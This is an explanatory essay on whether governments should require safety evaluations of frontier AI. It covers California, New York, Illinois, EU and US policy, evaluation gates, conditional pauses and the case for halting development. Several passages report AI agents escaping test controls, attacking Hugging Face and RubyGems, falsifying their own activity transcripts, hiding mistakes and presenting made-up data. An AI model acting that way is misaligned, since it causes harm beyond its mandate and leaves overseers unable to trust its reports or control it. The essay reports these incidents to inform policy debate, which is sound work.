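# Mandatory Safety Evaluations for Frontier AI and the Critique of Safetywashing

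## Safety evaluations and what the law now requires

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and a safety evaluation is any structured test or investigation of whether such a model could cause serious harm. People who believe that advanced AI could kill huge numbers of people or escape human control disagree about whether governments should require these evaluations. Some see mandatory tests as the most practical way to stop a dangerous model. Others think tests cannot show that a model is safe, and that companies will use a passed test to present continued risk-taking as safety, which these critics call safetywashing. Many of them want governments to halt the development of more capable models instead.

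Encode, PauseAI and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute are catastrophic-risk advocates, meaning they campaign on the danger of very large harms from AI. Encode, an advocacy group that began as a student organisation, co-sponsored California's frontier AI bills. PauseAI, a protest network, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group in Berkeley, campaign for a halt. The developers include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. METR, a nonprofit, is an independent evaluator, meaning a body outside the developers that tests their models or inspects their practices. It tests OpenAI and Anthropic models before release and receives computing credits from the laboratories it works with, as Hatheway reported in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* (2026). The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests models for the US government.

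State legislators Scott Wiener of California, Alex Bores of New York and Daniel Didech of Illinois wrote the American laws on frontier AI. In September 2026 all three asked the leading companies for an independently verified agreement to pace development until safety research catches up, according to Capitol Releases' *Lawmakers Behind State AI Safety Laws Call For Industry-Wide AI Safety Pact* (2026). A legislator can evidently write an evaluation law without believing that evaluations are enough.

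### Four kinds of evaluation

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare models. A well-known example is MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), a collection of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, including virology. A model's score is the percentage of questions it answers correctly. A regulator can use the scores to compare two models on the same questions, and can easily rerun the test on next year's models. But a higher virology score doesn't show whether a model could guide a novice through growing a virus, because that takes long stretches of troubleshooting that multiple-choice questions don't cover. The benchmark also doesn't define what score is dangerous, so lawmakers who want to attach consequences to a score of 85%, for example, would have to justify that threshold separately.

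A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model can do something harmful, such as help make a biological weapon. In July 2026, OpenAI was running an internal evaluation of this kind on hacking, with the models' safeguards lowered, when the models got past the controls that kept them off the internet. They then compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky*, from the Institute for Law & AI, reports that roughly 1,200 agents (copies of a model that work on their own towards a goal) were involved, and 700 of them later joined the attack. Some agents falsified the transcripts of their own activity, which evaluators normally rely on.

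A positive result like that one is easy to interpret, since a model that has broken into a company's systems is clearly able to do so. A negative result is much weaker evidence, because the model may lack the ability or the testers may have written poor prompts, allowed too few attempts or withheld a tool that a real attacker would have. Evaluators call the effort to draw out everything a model can do "elicitation". Neither result shows whether the model would do harm unasked, or whether a stranger could get harmful help despite the protections on the finished product.

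A propensity evaluation tests how a model tends to behave. One common design measures flattery. The tester asks a factual question, objects when the model answers correctly, and counts how often it abandons the correct answer. Other designs look for deception, for instance by giving a model a chance to hide a mistake. TheWrap's *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Signs Executive Order to Rein in AI* reports that in September 2026 OpenAI published six reports of misalignment incidents, including agents that covered up mistakes and presented made-up data as fact. A regulator can learn from a propensity evaluation how often the behaviour occurred in the situations the testers built. The rate may differ elsewhere, especially if the model can recognise that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness.

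A safeguard evaluation tests whether the protections around a model prevent misuse. The developer might hire skilled people to try to extract nerve-agent instructions from a model that normally refuses such requests and is protected by a filter, and record how many succeed and how long they take. If all of them fail, a regulator knows only that those people failed with those methods in that much time, and not whether a new method would work. The result also does not apply to a stolen copy of the model's weights (the numerical parameters that make up the model), because a thief can run the model without the filter and retrain it to stop refusing.

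A developer can truthfully report a good result from one kind of evaluation while having no result from another. It may be reasonable to offer a model with a dangerous ability and strong safeguards through a website, but reckless to publish the same model as a download. A law that requires only "safety evaluations" lets someone, usually the developer, choose which kinds to run.

### Four things that "mandatory" can mean

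Arguments about mandatory evaluation often conflate four legal duties. One is a duty to test, which requires developers to run evaluations chosen either by the state or by the developers themselves. Another is a duty to publish the results. A law may require a company to disclose the results of whatever tests it ran without requiring any particular test.

The value of requiring developers to admit independent evaluators depends largely on whether the evaluators may test the model or only check the company's paperwork against its stated procedures. It also depends on who chooses and pays them. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing in October 2026 that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the laboratories to keep the work, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026).

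An evaluation gate is a rule that a developer may not train a model further, use it internally or release it until it passes specified evaluations. Unlike the other duties, a gate requires a pass mark and someone with the authority to hold the model back. Companies can set gates for themselves. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, wrote in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (2026) that the company introduced a "mandatory alignment-evaluation gate" for its model Astra before broader internal use. Here, "mandatory" refers to a company rule that binds OpenAI's own staff.

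This table sets the law as it stands in December 2026 against the four duties.

| Law or policy | In force | Duty to test | Duty to publish results | Duty to admit independent evaluators | Evaluation gate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California SB 53 | Since January 2026 | Indirect: developers must follow their own published plan | Yes, in summary, by the time of release | No, but must disclose how far outsiders took part | No |
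| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Signed September 2026, with the main dates in 2027 and 2029 | No | No | No; they govern who may audit | No |
| New York RAISE Act | From 1 January 2027 | Same framework duty as California | Same as California | Same as California | No |
| Illinois SB 315 | From 1 January 2027, in stages | Indirect, through the developer's framework, from 2028 | Largely harmonised with California | Yearly compliance audit from 2028 | No |
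| EU AI Act | Yes | Yes, including adversarial testing | To regulators, not the public | Only when the Commission decides to evaluate a model | No |
| US federal policy | Voluntary agreements | No | No | No | No |

### California

In 2024 California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, Wiener's earlier bill, which would have required developers of certain powerful models to be able to shut them down fully and promptly. According to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026), his stated reason was that the bill set stringent standards by model size without adequately considering whether a system was used in a high-risk setting. Newsom then convened a group of experts, whose work led to Senate Bill 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. He approved it on 29 September 2025, according to the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025).

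AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces in full the definitions that determine who the law covers. A frontier model is one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including those used in later fine-tuning. A large frontier developer is a company that has trained or begun training such a model and, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. The statute addresses catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading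 the control of its developer or user.

A large frontier developer must write, publish, implement and comply with a safety framework, which is a plan that states the risks it tests for and what it will do about them. The framework must describe the developer's approach to ten matters, among which three of the four kinds of evaluation are recognisable. The developer must explain how it defines and assesses thresholds for dangerous capabilities, how it uses third parties to judge whether its mitigations work, and how it manages the risk that a model circumvents oversight during internal use. The ten matters include no benchmarks or state-designed tests, so the law requires testing only indirectly, by holding the developer to the plan it wrote.

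The duty to publish is firmer. Before or at the time it releases a new frontier model, a large developer must publish summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments, their results, and the extent to which third-party evaluators took part. A developer can therefore comply by posting the report as the model goes live, which gives outsiders no time to object before release. The developer may redact the report to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but it must describe the character of the redactions and keep the unredacted information for five years. Materially false statements about catastrophic risk are unlawful unless the developer made them in good faith and they were reasonable in the circumstances.

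The statute requires a developer to describe its approach to using outside evaluators and to report how far they took part. Those provisions set no minimum, so a developer that used none would seem to comply by saying so. The statute also does not make release conditional on evaluation results. The framework must cover how the company reviews its assessments when it decides whether to release a model or use it extensively inside the company, but the decision stays with the company. Because a developer must comply with its own framework, any release condition it writes into the framework is legally binding. However, the developer may change the framework as long as it publishes the new version with a justification within 30 days.

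The rationale for this arrangement is that the companies hold most of the expertise and the state lacks evidence. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes the statute as a way to generate evidence for later policy, with developers designing their own risk management and disclosing what supports it, and public bodies checking their claims. Sen. Scott Wiener's office made a more modest case in a press release, which presented the bill as making the companies' existing voluntary commitments, including safety testing, legally binding on all of them.

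California's reporting rules are weak because the state learns only about what companies choose to look for. Large developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, by default every three months. The Institute for Law & AI points out that a developer can limit what the office learns by assessing that risk less thoroughly. The incident rules have a similar gap. Three of the four categories of reportable "critical safety incident" apply only after physical harm or catastrophic damage has occurred, so developers will often not have to report an evaluation in which a model escapes its test environment and attacks another company's servers. The fourth category covers a model that deceives its developer to subvert monitoring in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. It sensibly excludes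 deception during an evaluation meant to provoke it, but it depends on a judgment about risk that the institute thinks no developer can make with confidence.

California has since added two laws about AI auditors, SB 813 and AB 1405. Newsom signed them on 9 September 2026, the same day that Lehane endorsed them and two other bills for OpenAI. SB 813 lets the state designate "independent verification organizations" with proven expertise in assessing AI risk. AB 1405 sets up a public registry of AI auditors and bars unregistered ones from conducting audits under state law from 1 January 2029. It also forbids auditors to evaluate their own earlier work or take on work where a financial or other interest would be expected to impair their objectivity. Neither law requires a developer to have an audit, as Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI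 Auditors* explains, although the headline of CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* suggests otherwise. The laws regulate who may sell audits. A developer that buys one may get some help in court, because SB 813 makes an audit "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm from a model.

Both laws define a covered audit as an assessment of the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law, so an auditor could complete one without running a dangerous-capability evaluation. The Business Software Alliance, a software trade association, opposed the bills anyway, arguing that a Californian auditing regime would add to regulatory fragmentation while national and international standards were still developing.

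The other two bills that OpenAI endorsed have little to do with testing frontier models. AB 1864, which requires companies that make synthetic DNA to follow federal screening standards, became law on 30 September, according to GovBuddy's *AB 1864* (2026). SB 1119 covered age checks, audits and parental controls for companion chatbots. TheWrap reports that Newsom signed a measure matching that description, called Adam's Law, so all four endorsed bills appear to have become law.

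On 18 September, after the Hugging Face attack and other incidents, Newsom ordered his agencies to implement the auditor laws faster. The agencies must publish the criteria for verification organisations by 1 May 2027 and open the registry by 1 December 2027. In November, a panel he convened under the same order recommended requiring independent testing and giving the state power to shut models down. These are still proposals, and the legislature does not return until 7 December.

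### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act originally differed more from California's law, but amendments brought the two close together. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 with a memorandum objecting that it would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity". On 27 March 2026 she signed amendments she had agreed on with the legislature. The amended law takes effect on 1 January 2027, so as of December 2026 it is not yet in force. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, the two states' laws require identical frameworks and transparency reports and share a definition of catastrophic risk. New York therefore matches California on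 the four duties.

The RAISE Act, however, creates an oversight office inside the Department of Financial Services, the state's financial regulator. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that the office can make rules. It can therefore spell out obligations in more detail without a new statute. The effect on testing will depend on the rules it writes.

Illinois is the first state to require outside audits of AI developers. Its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed in early July 2026, requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to hire an independent third party for a yearly compliance audit. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* describes this requirement as having no equivalent in California or New York. Only the state attorney general can enforce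 the law, and the penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones are small for companies of this size.

Under Illinois's frontier AI safety law, disclosures to the state and whistleblower protections start on 1 January 2027, but the framework and audit duties for large developers do not start until 1 January 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The audit checks whether a company complied with the law and its own framework. If the framework calls for few or weak evaluations, the company could pass and a regulator would still learn little about the model.

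Davis Wright Tremaine's lawyers argue that the three states have together created a de facto national standard, because developers will operate the same models in those states and everywhere else. That seems right about the large developers, though the practice they share will mostly be disclosure. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) defends disclosure as the right place to start, since the technology changes faster than prescriptive rules can.

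### The European Union

The EU's AI Act is the only one of these laws that directly requires testing. Article 55 requires providers of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", the Act's term for frontier models, to evaluate those models, including by adversarial testing, in which testers try to make a model misbehave or to defeat its protections. Providers must also track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that oversees these models.

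The details of the tests are in a Code of Practice, not in the Act itself. Developers can choose to sign the Code and follow it to demonstrate compliance, and OpenAI has signed. The Code calls for developers to report evaluation results for a "fully elicited" model, one whose testers have tried to draw out everything it can do. This partly addresses the problem of weak negative results. As the Institute for Law & AI explains, the Code binds neither companies nor courts. But the Commission has indicated that it will focus its enforcement on whether signatories follow the Code, and that signatories can count on increased trust.

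The results go to the regulator, and the Act does not generally require developers to publish them. It also does not routinely require outside testing before release, or set a test that every model must pass before going on sale. The Commission may evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so if the developer's documents leave compliance in doubt or if the Commission is investigating a systemic risk.

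The Act applies to models that a provider has placed on the EU market, but it is less certain whether it applies to models still in development or used only inside a company. The Hugging Face attack raises this question. The model mainly responsible was an internal one that OpenAI described as "not intended for public release", and the other, GPT-5.6 Sol, was released publicly during the incident. Some legal scholars argue that a model intended for the EU market must comply from the start of its development, with only enforcement waiting until launch. On that reading, the duty to test covers much more of what happens inside a laboratory. California's statute is clearer on this point because it expressly mentions internal use.

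European reporting rules also have a gap. The Act's definition of a "serious incident" was written for finished AI systems, and the closest category for the Hugging Face attack was serious harm to property, which here appears to mean physical property. The Commission's guidelines extend "serious incident" to serious cybersecurity breaches, but they are not binding. OpenAI reported the Hugging Face attack to the AI Office, but not a May 2026 incident in which its agents flooded RubyGems, a registry of software packages, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials.

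Britain, where much AI safety policy is also made, has no equivalent statute. *UK Wants to Lead the World on AI Safety* (Breese, 2026) quotes a lawyer at the firm CMS as saying that, apart from sector rules and general emergency powers, there is "nothing framed specifically at frontier models".

### US federal policy

Federal testing is voluntary. CAISI, which was the AI Safety Institute until the Trump administration reorganised it, evaluates models under agreements with their developers. It had agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, and in May 2026 it announced expanded ones with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It focuses on national-security risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. Hatheway accepts that these evaluations may be rigorous but denies that they are independent, because CAISI describes itself as industry's "primary point of contact" within the government. The objection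 has some force, though a government tester that needs developers' permission has reason to stay on good terms with them however it describes itself.

That same week *The New York Times* reported that the White House was considering an executive order on vetting new models before release. One option would have put intelligence and cybersecurity officials in charge of the review, which would not necessarily have led to anyone blocking a model. Executive Order 14409 came after that report. An executive order directs federal agencies and cannot impose a testing duty on private companies without a statute behind it. Congress had not passed one by the autumn. In September Lehane was still urging it to pass "mandatory, capability-based" rules with common testing requirements, and in November Newsom complained that President Trump "leaves AI regulation up to the companies themselves". A developer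 that withdrew from its agreement with CAISI would lose some goodwill in Washington but would not break a federal testing law.

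## The case for requiring evaluations

No American law makes a model's release depend on the result of a test. Supporters of an evaluation gate want to change that.

1. A frontier model could become able to help kill huge numbers of people or to escape its developer's control, and nobody knows in advance which model will be the first.
2. Evaluators who look hard enough can find such an ability before it does harm.
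3. A developer that finds it won't reliably stop, because its rivals would carry on.
4. A government can define the danger, and what counts as having dealt with it, clearly enough to enforce a halt.
5. Companies and legislators who would reject a halt today will accept one that starts only when a test finds the danger.
6. Governments should therefore require the tests and make further development depend on the results.

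Events could undermine any of the five premises. If a model passed a careful test of its hacking ability and then broke into a company, that would be evidence that evaluators can't find dangers in time. If developers routinely gave up profitable launches after bad results, a law would add little. Whether a government can define the danger clearly depends partly on how the law is drafted, and one advocacy group has tried to draft one.

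### A pause that starts with a test result

Advocates call this policy a conditional pause. Development continues until a standardised evaluation finds a stated danger, then stops until the developer shows that it has dealt with it. One version from 2023 covers self-replication, a model's ability to copy itself onto other computers and keep running there without human help. Evaluators would break self-replication into subtasks, and a developer would have to stop once its model could do about 80% of them with 80% reliability. A model at that level probably can't self-replicate yet, which leaves some room for error.

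The proponents of this version preferred it to an unconditional pause, such as a ban on anything more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. Safety researchers learn more from stronger models, so they would benefit more from a later pause. The evidence of danger would also be clearer by then, and governments would be more willing to maintain the pause. Companies could keep selling their existing products. The proponents conceded that a blanket ban is easier to explain and harder to game.

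A conditional pause never starts if the test misses the danger. Proponents suggested setting the trigger very low, for example when a model completes ten of the tasks that METR, then called ARC Evals, had written to test for self-replication. That would stop some harmless models, which seems acceptable if a miss could be catastrophic. But a low trigger only helps with dangers that someone thought to test for.

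Other objections apply to any pause. Less cautious developers could catch up while the careful ones wait, and progress could jump when the halt ends because chips and methods would have kept improving. The proponents gave both objections some weight, but thought they mattered less if a halt came late and had a clear end and broad support. That reply is strongest for developers under the same law, because a national halt would not bind laboratories abroad.

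Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, made the case in response to pause campaigners in 2023. He was partly defending his own work, since he had helped to draft Anthropic's responsible scaling policy, an early safety framework in which the company committed to hold back stronger models until its protections caught up. He welcomed the campaign for a pause but said it lacked a coherent policy and had become associated with a six-month halt that, in his view, nobody really wanted. He argued that anyone who wants a pause must have some idea of when it should end, and can press companies to write that condition into their scaling policies. People with no such condition want a permanent stop, which Hubinger didn't think companies or governments would agree to yet.

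In Hubinger's plan, companies would commit first and governments would follow, since legislators find it easy to impose a standard on a reckless minority once most of an industry has adopted it. He thought evaluators could already measure what a model is able to do, provided they retrained it to bring out hidden abilities, and that this was enough as long as models were unable to seize control. For a model that might be able to, evaluators would have to show that it wouldn't try, and Hubinger admitted that nobody knew how. He wanted scaling policies to leave that test explicitly unspecified, and he hoped interpretability research, the study of what goes on inside a neural network, would one day supply it. If it didn't, companies would be unable to scale past that point and would have a strong reason to move researchers from building models to understanding them. Critics replied that demanding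 concrete tests would push the field towards whatever it could already measure.

About half of this has happened. The findings in New York's law, published by the New York State Senate, are close to Hubinger's reasoning. They state that the major developers had already made safety frameworks an industry practice, but that not all of them disclosed enough, so the state needed to make disclosure mandatory. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, describes state laws converging on such frameworks. These laws do not include the gate, because each company writes its own framework.

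### One gate, step by step

In April 2024 the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group in Washington, published the Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act, a draft bill it hoped a legislator would introduce. The bill would have created a federal agency to license the most powerful models. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, went through it clause by clause in *RTFB* (2024). He takes the risk of catastrophe seriously, so his objections come from a sympathetic reader.

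The bill sorts models into tiers of concern. Companies have no duties for a model trained with fewer than 10^24 computing operations. A company planning a model with 10^25 operations, for example, must register the plan in advance, including the purpose, the location and the most computing it will use, and then test the model every month. If the model scores 80% on any of a list of benchmarks, the company must report this and stop training, because the model counts as a "high-concern" system and needs a permit. Any model at or very near the frontier also counts as one. This is a sensible use for a benchmark, because the score only has to show that someone should take a closer look at the model, not prove that it is dangerous.

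The company needs separate permits for its hardware, for training, for holding the model's weights and for deployment, and it must apply again whenever it changes the model substantially. The agency scores a training application on how well the company predicts the model's abilities and explains why they are safe, and on its plans to stop the model from escaping during training or to halt if the model develops unexpectedly. For deployment, the agency looks for evidence that the model is "robustly aligned", meaning that it reliably does what its makers intend, and for a plan to monitor it and shut it down. It also weighs the risk that the model could help with biological weapons or replicate on its own. It may demand outside audits and insurance.

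A panel of three judges, drawn at random from the agency's appointees, rules on the application within 60 days, with help from private technical evaluators. The judges can approve it, attach conditions, ask for revisions or refuse. The company can appeal to a board and then to the courts. Training the model after a refusal is a felony that carries 10 to 25 years in prison. In an emergency the president can suspend permits, seize weights or halt all frontier development for up to a year, and only Congress can extend the emergency beyond that.

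The bill has a further tier above "high concern" that it leaves almost empty, much as Hubinger had proposed for models that might seize control. The agency would have 12 months to define this tier and 30 months to set the conditions for deployment. It would have to consider, for example, whether the developer has mathematical proof that the system is aligned. Mowshowitz pointed out that no such system could meet these conditions at present, so the tier amounts to a ban until someone finds better techniques.

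He thought the core of the bill was right but several details were wrong. He considered the 10^24 threshold, a hundredth of the figure California later adopted, too low. He worried more about discretion. The judges would score a company partly on its reputation, with no published pass mark. A company could therefore spend a fortune on a model without knowing what would get it approved, and an administration could refuse a permit to a company it disliked. Fixed rules would remove that danger, but a determined company could follow them while defeating their purpose, and he saw no clean solution. His worry now looks justified. In 2026 the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, accused the Trump administration of operating the equivalent of a licensing regime while refusing to publish its framework.

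Mowshowitz also thought the penalties and appeals were backwards. Training after a refusal is a felony, but using or improving a frontier model without applying is only a misdemeanour, so a company that expects a refusal is better off not applying. The company also gets several chances to overturn a refusal, even though a wrong approval is more dangerous than a wrong refusal.

Opponents of regulation rejected the whole design. Will Duffield of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, called it an "abjectly unconstitutional system of prior restraint". Prior restraint means the government blocks speech before publication, which American courts rarely allow. *Governing AI R&D* (2025) partly answers this objection. It examined likely challenges under the First Amendment, administrative law and the Fourteenth Amendment, and concluded that lawmakers can restrict dangerous models if they draft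 the law carefully. No court has ruled on a permit law for AI models.

Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute called the bill the most authoritarian technology legislation he had read. He objected, among other things, that it would burden harmless systems such as weather models and force open-source projects to track their users. Jason Green-Lowe, the center's director, replied in *Letter to the Editor of Reason Magazine* that the bill exempts weather models and that open-source projects would pay no application fees. On Mowshowitz's reading, weather models are not quite exempt, but they need only a fast-track form of under two pages. Waiving the fees doesn't address the complaint about tracking. Anyone can copy and alter a model whose weights are public, so its publisher can't trace the users or shut the model down. Mowshowitz calculated that such a model would fail five of the bill's eight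 considerations for deployment. He accepted that result as the logical consequence of calling these models high-concern, and Green-Lowe could have defended it on the same grounds.

The following April, the Center for AI Policy (2025) released a revised bill that addressed some of these complaints. It exempted developers who spend less than $1 billion on training and moved much of the judgment to independent auditors, who would have to certify a developer's safeguards before a federal office decided on the permit. Congress has enacted neither version.

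### Tests as a source of evidence

Before legislators can make a model's release conditional on passing a safety evaluation, they have to agree on what is dangerous, and they often say they lack the evidence. When Governor Newsom vetoed California's SB 1047 in 2024, he insisted that the state's approach rest on "empirical evidence and science". Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) argue in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that a lack of evidence is a reason for policymakers to start by requiring companies to produce it.

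Casper and colleagues doubt that companies will volunteer the evidence, because they disclose selectively. After Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some users in February 2023, the company patched the problem but never published a report on the cause. A clean record is also weak evidence that a disaster won't happen. The space shuttle Challenger launched successfully nine times before it exploded in 1986, and those successes led engineers to neglect warnings.

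Casper and colleagues compare the debate with earlier ones over tobacco and fossil fuels. In 1965 a cancer doctor told Congress to take no action on smoking without "reasonably positive evidence", and in 1990 Fred Singer wrote that climate science was too uncertain to justify drastic action. Casper and colleagues quote both alongside a 2024 letter in which members of Congress urged Newsom to reject an AI bill. In the earlier debates, industries used calls for more research to delay regulation for years. Casper and colleagues suspect that some companies are doing the same with AI. They note that five of the 17 signatories of a prominent article calling for evidence-based AI policy had company ties that the article did not disclose.

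The comparison has limits. By 1965 researchers had linked smoking to cancer in large studies, and the industry was disputing evidence that already existed. In 2025 much of the concern about AI catastrophe still rested on forecasts. People also call for delay when the case for action is weak, so the similarity between the quotations is little evidence of how dangerous AI is. But the proposal needs only the claim that companies hold important information that they won't publish voluntarily, and OpenAI supplied an example in 2026. Its agents hijacked a German website and turned it into a bulletin board for other agents, and company officials kept this quiet for weeks after learning of it, according to The Standard's *OpenAI pushes for mandatory safety rules after rogue agent incidents*.

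Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what a company may do, from process regulation, which governs how it must do it. In the food industry, banning an ingredient is substantive regulation, while requiring a nutrition label is process regulation. Uncertainty can be a good reason to delay bans, but it is a reason to require labels sooner, since they cost little and supply the missing information. The table groups Casper and colleagues' 15 proposals, all of them process regulations, by purpose.

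| Purpose | Objectives |
| --- | --- |
| Build expertise in government | AI governance institutes |
| Record what exists | Model registration; model specifications and basic information; compute usage |
| Find and report risks | Internal risk assessments; independent third-party risk assessments; plans to minimise risks to society; monitoring reports after deployment; incident reporting |
| Document protections | Security measures; shutdown procedures; labels on AI-generated content |
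| Let others check | Availability of documentation; comparison of developers' documentation in court; whistleblower protections |

In February 2025, none of the seven jurisdictions examined (Brazil, Canada, China, the EU, South Korea, the UK and the US) fully required independent risk assessments. The United States fully met only one of the 15 objectives, by having a government AI institute. State laws have since added several others.

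Companies may complain about the burden. Casper and colleagues reply that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had already publicly promised to do the most demanding items, such as risk assessments. To the complaint that disclosure leads to stricter rules, they answer that it would do this only by persuading people, and that a democratic society shouldn't need protection from information. A harder problem, as with California's reports on internal use, is that a company can look less hard for risks. Lawyers already advise firms to keep hazards out of written documents. Casper and colleagues want courts to compare a developer's records with those of its peers, which would make sparse records a liability, though only after someone has sued.

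These arguments support duties to test and to publish, but not a gate on releases, because Casper and colleagues accept that limited understanding can justify postponing limits on what developers do. A legislator could accept their whole paper and still leave each release decision to the company. To justify a gate, advocates also need to show that companies won't stop on their own, and the companies have begun to provide support for that claim.

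### Why companies ask for mandates

In May 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, proposed that an American or global agency license the most powerful AI systems, according to PBS's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman testifies before Senate Judiciary Committee* (2023). He told the senators that the agency should be able to revoke licences, and that models should have to pass specific tests before deployment, such as a test of whether they can replicate and escape "into the wild". He also wanted independent audits. Two years later, he and other executives urged a different Senate committee to take a hands-off approach, which Lima-Strong (2025), in *Transcript*, called "a notable shift in posture".

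In June 2026, OpenAI moved part of the way back. Its *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) proposed that CAISI evaluate the most capable models before public release, once it has the expertise and capacity. CAISI's role would be to recommend mitigations, "not to approve or block deployments". If an evaluation ran late, the developer could release the model without penalty. Congress would also preempt, or override, state laws on the same risks. That month Altman urged Congress to reject any requirement for federal approval before release, according to The Next Web's *Sam Altman tells Congress to fund AI testing*. President Trump had just signed an order asking companies to submit models for up to 30 days of voluntary testing.

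In September Lehane went further, writing that AI-accelerated AI development "demands more than voluntary commitments". He argued that AI was already speeding up the research that produces the next models, and that a recent jump in capabilities had led OpenAI to back bills it had previously declined to endorse. He wanted governments to set shared standards for when development should slow or stop, and said that meeting them should come before growth in capabilities. He named no federal bill, as Diario TI's *OpenAI pide reglas federales obligatorias para la seguridad de la IA avanzada* (2026) pointed out, and did not say who would enforce a stop. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*, mistakenly listed mandatory evaluation gates among his requests. The gate in Lehane's essay was OpenAI's own internal step for Astra.

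A company can have an honest reason to want a mandate. If it alone delays a model, it bears all the losses, and a rival may release something just as dangerous. A rule that applies to every company removes the advantage of rushing. But companies may have other motives too. OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares to the public, which gave them reason to look responsible and to prefer one predictable national rule. NDTV's *In Shift, OpenAI Calls For US Regulations On Most Powerful AI Models* reports that critics close to the White House say the companies want rules that protect their dominance and raise costs for smaller competitors.

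The charge about smaller competitors looks weak, because Lehane asked for rules that cover only a handful of well-resourced laboratories and exempt startups. A challenger would face the costs only when it reached the frontier. OpenAI has also endorsed Illinois's compulsory audits, which bind OpenAI itself, and Nathan Calvin of Encode, which often opposes the company, was "pleasantly surprised", according to Politico's *Inside the next phase of OpenAI’s political strategy*.

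The suspicion is more convincing when it concerns the form of the mandate. In 2023 Altman wanted a licence that the government could withdraw, but in June 2026 OpenAI wanted an evaluation that could not stop a release, and it wanted Congress to displace state laws on the same risks. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) objected that Congress could do so before anyone had developed the methods for the federal evaluations. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*, welcomed most of the plan and thought a time-limited evaluation hard to oppose. But he feared that Congress would water down state rules that were already weak, that the administration might not enforce them, and that politicians would then treat the problem as solved.

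He also asked what would happen if an evaluation came back "flashing red". He expected national security officials to step in, with or without legal authority, and the laboratories to cooperate. He may well be right, but those officials would then decide without written criteria, a deadline or an appeal, which would give them more discretion than the 2024 bill gave its judges.

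## The case for stopping development instead of testing it

Requiring models to pass safety evaluations works only if evaluators find the danger in time, and advocates of a halt think they won't. On 30 November 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an outline for federal legislation that included independent testing and a government power to block unsafe models. The same day, Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, wrote in an essay that regulating models case by case was doomed. According to Common Dreams, they argued that neither scientists nor regulators know how to reliably determine what dangers a model might pose later. They feared that companies would "continue dangerously but now with a stamp of approval".

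### Stopping before anyone can see the danger

A regulator needs to know what a model can do during a test and what it will be able to do after users have connected it to other software, run many copies together or retrained it. Harm can also occur before testing is finished. The Hugging Face attack happened during an evaluation, so a check at release would have come too late to prevent it.

*stop ai now*, an essay by a former student of the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, compares AI development to a runaway train heading for a cliff. Bengio himself compares it to racing into a bank of fog. The essay concedes that there may be no cliff, but argues that if there is one, the passengers can't see it in time to stop unless the train is going very slowly. As evidence, it says that the speed of progress has repeatedly surprised people for as long as its author has worked in the field.

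The disagreement with supporters of a gate is about safety margins. Suppose a law stops development when a model reaches some trigger level. The trigger works if the gap between that level and the dangerous one is larger than the amount a model can improve between two tests plus the amount by which testers underestimate it. Supporters of a conditional pause try to widen the gap by setting the trigger low. Supporters of an immediate halt answer that nobody knows how much a model can improve between tests or how far testers underestimate it, so nobody can say how low the trigger must be. That is a good answer to claims that a particular trigger is safe, but it also creates a problem for the halt, because people who can't tell when AI becomes dangerous will struggle to tell when it is safe to resume.

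Many advocates of stopping development would ban superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses people in most kinds of thinking, until scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely and the public strongly supports going ahead. One draft international agreement would postpone superintelligence until researchers have developed proper protections, which could take decades.

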